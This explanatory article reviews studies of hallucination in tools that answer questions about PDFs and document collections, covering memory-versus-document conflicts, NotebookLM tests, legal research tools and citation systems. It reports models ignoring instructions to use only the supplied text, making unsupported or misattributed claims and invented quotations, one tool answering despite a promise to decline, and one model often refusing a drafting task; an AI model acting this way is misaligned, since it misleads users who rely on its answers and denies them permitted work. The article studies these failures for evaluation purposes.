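With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. Stating the rule matters because a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong definition of an acronym, and the model has no other guide to how cautious it should be. When the questions included the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

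SimpleQA tests what a model remembers from training, so this experiment doesn't show how well a stated penalty would work with a PDF. The benchmarks also can't fully explain fabrication, because developers of open models compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models' fabrication rates ranged from 1% to 78% in Roig's test. GLM 4.5 found 98% of the facts in single documents, so its low fabrication rate did not come from abstaining too often.

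## Altered documents: when the text contradicts what the model learned

Roig filled his documents with invented facts so that no model could have learned the answers in training. To test whether a model follows an instruction to use only a document, researchers instead change a fact that the model probably learned. If a page and the model's training data both give 1620 as the year of a battle, the answer "1620" could have come from either source. If researchers change the page to 1640, the answer shows which source the model used.

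### An early test with doses, dates and records

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without the source page, to show what it remembered, and then with altered versions of the page. For doses, records and news, the researchers multiplied the correct number by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They shifted years by up to a century in either direction. They changed names slightly ("Bob Green" to "Rob Greene"), substantially, or absurdly ("Blob Lawnface").

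The prompt told the models to use the page but didn't restrict them to it. The first two columns of figures cover cases where the model's memory was right and the page was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Repeated the page's error | Kept its own right answer | Page right, memory wrong: used the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
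| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

In the remaining cases, the answer matched neither the page nor the answer the model gave without it. For example, one question asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee. The correct year is 1976. GPT-4o answered 1975 without the page, and 1977 when given a page altered to say 1987.

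Wu and colleagues wanted models to give true answers, so they counted it as a failure when a model repeated an error in the document, and they ranked Claude Opus first. Someone who wants to know what a PDF contains would nearly reverse that ranking, because Claude Opus gave answers that differed from the document more often than any other model.

The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. Claude Opus repeated errors of the same size 30% less often than GPT-4o. Models also followed the page less often when they were more confident in their own answers, with the share of answers that matched the page falling by up to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer. A model has no memory of a private lease, so it should usually follow the lease's text, except where a clause departs from what leases normally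 contain.

Most PDF tools send the model several passages. When the researchers added four related documents to each altered page, GPT-4o repeated the error 38% of the time instead of 58%. But Claude Opus used the right page less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%.

### One dose, four outcomes

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference page gave 30 mg. Without the page, GPT-4o wrongly answered 20 mg. The table shows what can happen when it receives a page with the right or wrong dose.

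| | Answer follows the page | Answer comes from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The page is right (30 mg) | 30 mg: true and supported | 20 mg: false and unsupported |
| The page is wrong (45 or 300 mg) | 45 mg: false but supported | 20 mg: false and unsupported |

GPT-4o produced three of these four outcomes. It followed the page when the page gave the correct dose of 30 mg, and also when it gave 45 mg, the more believable of the two errors. When the page gave 300 mg, the model answered 20 mg, which avoided the absurd dose but was still wrong. It did not answer 20 mg when the page was correct.

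If the model had remembered the right dose, 30 mg, its answer about the page that lists 300 mg would have been true. It would still have been a hallucination in the sense used here, because the page doesn't support it. With the correct page, answers from memory and from the page would both have been 30 mg.

A perfectly restricted tool would always stay in the middle column, so it would repeat every error in the document. If a share $w$ of the facts people ask about are wrong in the document, a share $1-w$ of its answers are true. Now suppose another tool follows the document with probability $f$ and otherwise answers from memory, which is right with probability $m$. Its share of true answers is

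$$f(1-w)+(1-f)\,m$$

Without the pages, GPT-4o answered 47% of the ClashEval questions correctly. If 5% of a document's facts are wrong, a tool that answers only from the document gives true answers 95% of the time. A tool that answered one question in ten from memory, with GPT-4o's accuracy, would give true answers about 90% of the time. Restricting the tool to the document gives more true answers whenever the document is right more often than the model's memory. This comparison assumes that the tool departs from the document at random. Real models depart from it more often when a figure is absurd, which would narrow the gap.

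### When the instruction is to use only the document

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 models, with instructions to answer "using only the information provided in the context". For about 1,000 school science questions, the context contained several paragraphs of false evidence for a wrong answer, written by a language model. In one example, the question is why a tree branch floats, and the text describes iron-like compounds that make wood magnetic. The right response under the instruction is "Wood is magnetic".

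Without any text, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false text, it gave the answer the text supported only 47.5% of the time, although people could easily find that answer in 95% of sampled cases, so the instruction didn't confine the model to the document.

The low figure is partly due to the design. The claims were blatantly false, and ClashEval had already shown that models resist such claims more. The true answer was also on the list of options. The models had to reply with the exact answer, so they could not choose the document's answer and add a warning.

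The problem persists in newer models. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) asked each model questions in several wordings to establish what it had learned, then wrote passages that agreed or disagreed with that knowledge. The implausible passages were far-fetched, such as one that attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on passages that agreed with its knowledge, the largest gap of the six models tested.

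Telling GPT-5.2 to do the opposite, ignoring the passage and using only its own knowledge, also failed. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contained an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Telling a model to use one source reduces the other's influence but does not remove it.

The models had little trouble when they only had to copy a sentence from the passage. This may explain the much milder result in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), in which nine open models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. On a scale of 1 to 5, faithfulness to the list averaged 4.49 for true facts and 4.44 for false ones. Adding an instruction to treat the facts as authoritative made almost no difference.

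The task is close to copying, and the models often hadn't learned the facts that the altered text contradicted. When asked to sort the lists into true, false and fictional, the best model got only 54% right. When a fact was famous, a model could still replace the altered value with the one it had learned. Given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the real year, despite instructions to preserve every value.

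Whether a model follows the text or its memory depends heavily on the wording of both the text and the question. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on memory. But rephrasing the question, for instance as a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could change how often a model used its memory by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent false passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer.

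Similar differences help explain why earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models answered from memory 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped single names, while models in a later study followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. No single percentage therefore describes how often a model follows the text over its memory. A PDF normally contains fluent passages, so a plausible error in one is likely to reach the answer.

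### Leaks from memory that happen to be true

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives a simple example in which a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned it in training and cited the document because it agreed. The answer and the citation are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened.

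In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often this happens by altering the text after the model had answered. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the answer as coming from memory.

This accounted for 1.2% of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, and 15.7% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. The rate rose with size within the Qwen family, to 13.3% at 14 billion weights. The researchers couldn't use the method on leading closed models, which don't provide the probabilities needed for other parts of the study.

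The size of the change mattered here too. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. An early version of the test exaggerated the problem because it left the passage titles unaltered. A model could read the right year in "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be using its memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

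Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory 35 out of 426 times, and cited a passage each time. None of the cited passages contained the number in the answer, so a reader who checked the citations would have caught every error. If the passages had not been altered, the same 35 numbers would have matched the text, and checking the citations would not have revealed that the model had answered from memory.

Automatic checks did no better than chance, even on the altered passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explains why no check of the text could show that an answer about an unaltered document came from the model's training. But answers from training contradicted the altered passages, and the program missed this, so the checker was also weak.

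One can also remove the key information and ask again, as *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes. If the model still gives the right answer, it probably knows the fact from training, but that doesn't prove it used its memory the first time. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the number without any passages in 220 cases, yet in 191 of them it followed the altered text when given that text.

A true answer that the document supports does no harm, even if the model recalled it from training, but it can lead readers to trust the tool too much. A tenant might try a tool on a standard lease, find every answer correct and conclude that it reads leases reliably. If the next lease has an unusual notice period, the same tool may give the usual one. Answers recalled from training are also hard to notice when the document doesn't address the question, because a reader who knows the subject will recognize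 them as true and have no reason to check the text.

### Obeying the document or flagging the conflict

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a document contradicts its training. One view is that it should report what the document contains and let the reader judge whether it is accurate. *HalluLens* (2025) describes this standard in its account of FaithEval, where answers should be consistent with the text even if they are not factually accurate.

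The best argument for strict obedience to the document is that users often need to know what it says. If a contract sets a notice period of five months, a lawyer needs to know that, however unusual it is. If a tool silently changed 2013 to 1620 in its answer, a proofreader could miss the mistake in the document. The document may also be right and the model out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final, which would have learned that Argentina are the champions, while a later report would name Spain.

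The other view is that a model should answer from the document and also point out the conflict. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) were early to ask what a model should do when the two disagree, and they tested whether models could locate a conflict and give both answers. Pointing out the conflict suits a patient reading a leaflet or a student using old lecture notes, who may not know enough to spot an error before acting on it. The warning has to be separate from the answer, so that the reader still gets the document's figure and can tell what came from outside it. For example, a model could say, "The leaflet gives 45 mg. This differs from what I learned in training, so check it."

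Current models don't reliably mention when a document contradicts what they learned. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on false documents about health, psychology and economics. They used only questions that all five models could usually answer correctly without a document. In a multiple-choice test that also included FaithEval and another older set, the models usually chose the false answer on every set except FaithEval. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

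Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which many chat programs hide, than in their answers. Some responses mentioned the conflict but still adopted the document's false answer. The researchers call that a failure, but it is close to ideal for someone asking about a PDF.

In a second experiment, the models had to use the false documents for realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so readers get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to notice. Claude Sonnet 5 often refused the task, while GPT-5.4 more often completed it and corrected the claim. The models had no instruction to use only the document or to report conflicts, and either instruction might change these figures.

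Asking a model to warn about conflicts can lower its accuracy when there are none. When Ming and colleagues told models to reply "conflict" if the documents they received disagreed with one another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on normal documents with no disagreement fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's fell from 85% to 83%. Asking models to flag conflicts with what they learned in training could cause more false alarms, because what they learned is often wrong.

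For most people asking about a PDF, the better default is to give the document's answer and add a separate warning when it contradicts what the model learned, since they can ignore a mistaken warning but can't act on one they never get. Giving only the document's answer is better for someone extracting hundreds of figures into a spreadsheet, where comments would get in the way, or for a lawyer who needs only the wording of a contract.

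A tool could look for conflicts by asking each question twice, with and without the document. But GPT-4o's memory was wrong on 53% of the ClashEval questions, so a warning at every mismatch would flag about half of the correct pages. Wu and colleagues instead kept whichever answer the model gave with higher confidence, after adjusting the two confidence scales. This raised GPT-4o's share of right answers from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly chose its memory over the document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. A PDF tool could use the same comparison to decide when to add a warning, while leaving the document's answer in place.

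## A newsroom test of NotebookLM, ChatGPT and Gemini

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 didn't always keep to the supplied text when told to use nothing else, but Google promises that NotebookLM, its tool for asking questions about uploaded documents, will. Google's help page *Use chat in NotebookLM*, from March 2026, says that "Chat responses in NotebookLM only use data from your sources." Google's *Frequently asked questions*, from May, adds that the tool "won't provide a response" if the answer isn't in the source material. If both promises held, NotebookLM would never answer from training memory or make up an answer to a question the document doesn't cover.

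Google has since changed both the tool and its promises about it. It renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook in July 2026. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) describes it as the same standalone product, with more than 30 million users. Google's August help page, *Learn about Gemini Notebook*, omits the sentence about not responding and says only that the tool is "designed to answer questions" from the user's sources. *Use chat in Gemini Notebook*, Google's help page from November, still has the line about using only the user's sources. But it introduces experimental features that let the chat search the web and work "with or without sources", and warns users to double-check the results.

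Hovering over a NotebookLM citation shows the quoted source text, and clicking it opens the source at that point. If a source is very short, NotebookLM cites the whole document instead of a passage. According to Google's *General Information*, a help page from 2024, NotebookLM searched for relevant parts only when the sources were too long for the model's context window. If that still holds, NotebookLM may give the model a single PDF in full, without searching it first.

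Some users believe the promises. In interviews for *Medical Students' Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models*, students said NotebookLM made them more confident in the answers, and one thought it "kind of" solved the problem of hallucinations.

### A blank page and 121 exam questions

Lin and Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Source-Based Large Language Models for Preclinical Dermatology Education*, mainly compared NotebookLM with and without students' notes, but they also tested the promise not to respond. Since the tool needs at least one source, they uploaded a PDF of a blank page for the test without notes. In December 2024 they gave it 121 multiple-choice dermatology questions of the kind used in a US medical licensing exam, three times each.

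A tool that answered only from its sources would have declined all 363 times. NotebookLM failed to choose an answer only 38 times, or about 10%. It probably declined more often at first, because Lin and Cho asked each question up to three times before recording a missing answer. It had 2 missing answers in the first round, 19 in the second and 17 in the third, so it could answer a question in one round and decline it in another.

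With a blank page, NotebookLM got 81 of the 121 questions right in the majority of the three rounds, far more than guessing would achieve. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that received no documents, got 78. With 884 pages of students' notes, NotebookLM got 90, only nine more than with the blank page. The medical knowledge in the blank-page answers must have come from training. Judged against the PDF, all 325 blank-page answers are hallucinations, including the correct ones.

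The result shows that no technical barrier enforced Google's promise, but it doesn't show how today's tool would handle a lease without a pet clause. An exam question contains a patient description and a list of possible answers, which a model can use to choose an answer, and a model may treat a blank page as no document at all.

### Forty responses about the TikTok ban

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos compared NotebookLM with ChatGPT and Gemini on work a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The collection totaled about 923,000 tokens, or about 1,150 pages.

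The researchers wrote five questions. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a ban. Another asked for a comparison of the Supreme Court ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* with a Washington Post article about the case. The most specific asked for the arguments in the ruling point by point, with testimonies, data and page numbers.

Each tool answered every question with random samples of 10 and 100 documents, which always included the ruling and the article. NotebookLM and Gemini also answered with all 300, but ChatGPT's projects could hold only 100. One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them.

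| Tool, July–August 2025 | How the model received the documents | Responses | Share with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | Search, with citations | 15 | 13% | 3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Search | 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | All in the prompt | 15 | 40% | 4 |

(The paper's results section swaps the response counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rate is 40% either way.)

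ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated in the same share of responses, but Gemini produced more hallucinations overall. Multiplying the last two columns gives an average of 0.4 hallucinations per response for NotebookLM, 0.6 for ChatGPT and 1.6 for Gemini, so ChatGPT was much closer to NotebookLM than to Gemini on this measure.

One question also accounts for much of the gap. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated every time they compared the ruling with the article, whatever the sample size, and this produced five of their ten responses with hallucinations. On the other four questions, they hallucinated in 5 of 20 responses (25%), and NotebookLM did so in at most 2 of 12 (17%).

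### Unsupported descriptions and lost attribution

Hagar and colleagues found that most of the hallucinations were errors of interpretation, and few involved invented names or numbers. The tools also made up several quotations, which are serious errors for a journalist, and expanded one acronym wrongly. The errors of interpretation took two main forms.

In the first, the model described a document in a way the text didn't support, saying for example that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". In the second, which the researchers call attribution drift, the model restated someone's opinion as fact. For example, it presented a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed.

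The table gives a constructed example of each, based on the imaginary report on a city's water supply.

| Error | Text in the report (constructed) | Answer (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported description | The city lost 18% of its treated water to leaks in 2020. | The report, written to persuade councillors to pay for repairs, puts losses at 18% in 2020. |
| Lost attribution | Councillor Reyes told the inquiry that the water company had hidden leaks from the regulator. | The water company hid leaks from the regulator. |

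The first answer gives the right figure but mentions persuading people, which the report doesn't. The second states an accusation as fact. A user who checked the report would find a passage about hidden leaks and might take it as confirmation without noticing who made the claim. Writing that the company "is seen as" having hidden leaks would be little better, because it doesn't say who sees it that way. Hagar and colleagues also found hedges like this.

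The researchers rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning clearly false but plausible, and five (14%) as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, which the document it cited didn't mention.

Some readers would be less strict about the descriptions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on grading AI-written medical notes, notes that clinicians readily accept paraphrases and inferences that a language model may reject when told to grade strictly against the source. Most people would accept that a Washington Post article is for a general audience. A tool asked to compare that article with a court ruling is likely to make such a remark, which may be why two of the tools hallucinated on that question every time.

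Leaving out who made a claim is harder to excuse. If the document contains only the landlord's claim that the tenant owes £900, it doesn't support the sentence "the tenant owes £900".

### Why better passages don't prevent these errors

A search can only change which text the model receives. To answer a question about Reyes's accusation, the model needs the passage that contains it, which already names her. Even a perfect search would send that passage, and the model could still leave out her name. Dropping the passage would prevent the error but leave the model unable to answer the question.

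Finding the report's purpose is a different problem. The report doesn't state one, so the tool has no passage to retrieve. Whatever text the tool sends, the model can add a purpose that seems plausible from its training, since many reports on leaks argue for repairs.

In the formula for the rate of hallucinated answers, $H=ar\,e+(1-ar)\,f$, both errors belong to $e$, the chance of an unsupported statement when the model has the answer. If the document answers every question and the search never fails, $ar=1$ and the formula reduces to

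$$H=e$$

A model that adds a purpose or drops a speaker in 5% of such answers will therefore still do so in 5% of them even with a perfect search. This fits the newsroom test, where Gemini made both kinds of error even though it received all the documents in its prompt and did not depend on a search to find them.

Some attributions can be lost when a passage break separates the speaker's name from the claim and the search returns only the claim. Overlapping passages would help in that case.

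Otherwise, the problem has to be fixed when the model writes its answer. Hagar and colleagues recommend that developers keep the speaker's name attached to a claim at every step and mark the tool's interpretations separately from what it extracted, but they didn't test either measure.

### Explaining NotebookLM's lead

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its search and explicit citations. Citations could plausibly help, because a model that has to attach a quotation to each claim has less room for unsupported remarks. Search alone is a weaker explanation, since ChatGPT also searched its documents. NotebookLM may not have searched the smallest samples, because ten documents of average length come to about 31,000 tokens, roughly as long as the tenant's lease, and would probably have fitted in its context window.

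NotebookLM runs on a Gemini model, but not necessarily the one in the Gemini app. Google said on its 2024 help page that NotebookLM was using Gemini 1.5 Pro that July and that this could change. The researchers could not control settings such as temperature in any of the three tools.

Response length could also matter, but the paper doesn't report it. If each sentence had an independent 2% chance of containing a hallucination, about 13% of seven-sentence responses and about 40% of 25-sentence responses would contain at least one, which are the rates in the study. This is only an illustration, because the study's hallucinations came in clusters, but it shows that a tool can get a lower rate per response just by writing less.

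NotebookLM's lead could also be due to chance. If the 12 bad responses had fallen at random among the 40, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer of them about 7% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because each tool answered the same five questions repeatedly. A second person checking the sentences might also have disagreed about which were inferences and which were hallucinations.

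The evidence is better that good sources reduce hallucinations in general. *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* compared cancer-question chatbots that had different reference material. Hallucinations appeared in 2% of responses when the chatbot used a curated cancer information service, 18% when it used Google search results and 39% when it had no reference material. The version of the language model made no difference. But source quality can't explain NotebookLM's lead in the newsroom test, because all three tools used the same documents.

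The newsroom test is therefore stronger evidence about the kinds of error the tools make than about which tool is best. It gives a modest reason to prefer a tool with citations. Hagar and colleagues describe the findings as directional, not as precise error rates.

The ranking may also be out of date. Wuellner and Bin Shafqat (2026) announced in *Do better research with NotebookLM* that Google had moved the tool to Gemini 3.5. In Google's own comparisons, the new version beat the old one 65% of the time on average and 69.9% of the time on large documents. These win rates don't measure how often either version hallucinates, because one answer can beat another even if both contain unsupported statements.

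### Tests with one document or a few

Someone who uploads a single PDF can't get an answer from the wrong document, but attribution still matters in minutes, court rulings and inquiry reports, which each contain claims by many people.

*Navigating the Seas of AI*, published in March 2026, includes a test with one PDF, a 269-page guide to Italian ports and coasts. NotebookLM scored a perfect 1.0 for both factual correctness and faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved text supports the statements in an answer. But the test had only 25 questions, and a tool that fails on 11% of questions would still have about a 5% chance of answering all 25 correctly. A language model scored the answers. The questions were also simple, such as what the typical winds are in Genoa, and left little room for interpretation.

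That study was mainly about a tool that used small language models. One of the tool's failures shows the limits of a minimum search score, the safeguard that pdfGPT lacked. When asked about the main dangers in the port of Naples, the tool found no passage that met the minimum score, although the guide warns of ferries crossing at high speed. The prompt told the models to admit when they didn't know, but one version of Phi-3.5 still produced a list that included piracy, smuggling and tsunamis.

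Outsiders can't easily trace NotebookLM's errors to a particular step. *MedDiscover* tested it with 30 questions on ten research papers but couldn't fully score the search, because NotebookLM doesn't show the text it retrieved. If an answer leaves out an exception, a user can't tell whether the search missed it or the model ignored it.

The errors may also depend on the task. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a 2026 review, used NotebookLM to extract details such as methods and results from published studies. The researchers checked every entry against the articles and found few discrepancies, mostly small errors in numbers, though they give no count. This is nearly the opposite of the newsroom pattern, probably because filling in a table rarely involves describing a document's purpose or repeating someone's opinion.

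## Legal research tools: what a citation does and does not show

Hagar and colleagues thought citations helped explain why NotebookLM made fewer errors than its rivals. Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have made much stronger claims. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI tool "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and later bought Casetext, claimed that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool.

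Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study led from Stanford University. The companies had published no evidence for the claims.

### 202 legal questions

The study covered three RAG tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search court decisions, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only guides written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without search.

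They registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later choose the ones that made the tools look worst. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. The answers to seventy depended on the place or date, for instance because a court had overturned an earlier rule. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistake about the law. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

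The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without a citation. A second person independently graded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade as the first 85% of the time.

| Tool, March–May 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
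|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without search | – | – | 43% | – |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none had a rate close to zero. Ask Practical Law AI's overall rate was low because it seldom gave a complete answer, and nearly half of the complete answers it did give were hallucinated.

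Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If every hundred words had the same independent chance of containing a mistake, Lexis+ AI's rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length. On that rough assumption, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two tools.

The first version of the study had no results for AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company gave the researchers access after they released their findings, and they added the tool to the study in June 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI after the tests. It wrote that "our promise is not perfection" and promised only that all linked citations are free of hallucination.

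These percentages are now old. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. Another LLRX article, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), says models have improved fairly consistently with each generation, but its chart comparing legal tools still uses the 2024 results. Today's tools may well do better. The study is still useful because it documents kinds of error that are hard to spot in any tool that cites its sources.

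### Real cases that don't support the answer

Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it misinterprets the source it cites for a key claim, or if that source doesn't apply. Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement is correct and the case is real, but *Miranda* is about the rights of suspects during police questioning, so a lawyer who checked only that the case exists would miss the error.

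Lexis+ AI made a similar error when the researchers asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search returned this case because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short text uses the word "judge" nine times. The citation still meets LexisNexis's promise in the narrowest sense, since it links to a real case.

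Other errors are harder to catch because the cited case contains much of the answer's wording. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited *Byrd v. State*. In that case, Missouri's supreme court described the law but also struck it down. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*. The court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. Hagar and colleagues found the same loss of attribution in the newsroom test.

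### Which of these errors can happen with one PDF

A legal research tool has to find the right documents among a vast number. The tests on company filings showed that this is much harder than searching one PDF.

The legal tools list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out the likely causes of each hallucination. A hallucination can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

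| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source doesn't apply (wrong place, court or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

With a single PDF, the first cause should matter less, and the second mostly disappears because the user has already chosen the document. If someone uploads an overruled judgment and the tool reports it accurately, the answer is misleading about the law but is not a hallucination in the sense used here. The problem can still occur within one PDF when an amendment at the back replaces a clause at the front.

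Misreading doesn't depend on the size of the collection. It contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, which is about 20% of all its answers, and to about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers. Those figures come from difficult legal questions, so a tool answering simple questions about a lease should misread less often.

### Three properties of a citation

Suppose a PDF tool answers that the tenant must give two months' notice, and cites a clause on page 12 of the lease. A reader might assume three things about that citation:

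- The passage exists, so page 12 really contains the clause.
- The passage supports the sentence. It wouldn't if the clause set the notice that the landlord must give.
- The model used the passage to write the sentence. It might instead have recalled from training that two months is common, then found a clause that agreed.

*Luther v. Locke* has the first property but not the second. A citation can also have the first two but lack the third, and a reader can't detect that. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* calls a citation "faithful" only if it has all three.

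The first two are enough for someone who only wants to know the notice period, but the third matters when deciding how far to trust the tool with another lease.

### Quotations copied by software

A model that types out a quotation itself can change a word or invent the whole passage. In January 2025, Anthropic released Citations, a feature that avoids this, for developers to build into their own tools (Willison, *Anthropic's new Citations API*, 24 January 2025).

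The software first extracts the text of a PDF and splits it into sentences, which Claude receives along with the question. When Claude cites something, it writes a short pointer to one or more sentences, and the software inserts the original text and page number. The model never retypes the quotation, so it can't misquote. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Citations*, the citations are therefore "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents.

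That guarantees the first property, with one qualification. The software copies the extracted text, including any character-recognition errors.

The second property has no such guarantee, because looking up a pointer doesn't involve comparing the quotation with the claim. The model could write "The tenant may leave without notice after two months" and point to the sentence "The tenant must give two months' notice." The quotation and page number would be correct, but the answer would be wrong. Still, Anthropic reports that in its own tests, the feature was more likely to cite the most relevant quotations than a model simply prompted to give citations.

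Anthropic's (2025) launch announcement also implies the third property, describing the citations as references to the exact sentences that Claude "uses to generate responses". But a citation shows only which sentence the model cited, and the model could cite a sentence that matches an answer it generated from its training data.

In a testimonial in the same announcement, Endex, which makes software for financial firms, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. One would expect that drop if most of the problems were broken or invented references. The figure combines two kinds of problem and doesn't show how often the cited sentences supported the claims.

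Citations can't point to images or to scanned pages without a text layer. The end page in a citation is the first page after the quotation, so for a quotation on page 5, the software returns a start page of 5 and an end page of 6. A developer who displayed both would send readers to a page they don't need. This is easy to correct, unlike pdfGPT's page labels, which can be wrong before the model receives them.

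### Checking quotations against their sources

A tool can also let the model copy passages and check them afterwards. In *EvidenT*, Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at the financial data company Bloomberg. They had first given an ordinary RAG assistant to 55 employees for a month and found that it sometimes made up web addresses for its sources. It also sometimes cited a real document that didn't contain the text the answer was based on, which they call citation drift.

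EvidenT first asks a language model to copy relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. A program then checks how much of each passage occurs in the document it supposedly came from, usually in sequences of five words:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{sequences in the passage that also occur in the document}}{\text{all sequences in the passage}}$$

If the overlap is above 70%, the program keeps the passage. If it is lower but not zero, the program keeps only the matching part. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents and corrects the source if it finds the passage there. Otherwise it drops the passage. The model then writes an answer from the passages that remain.

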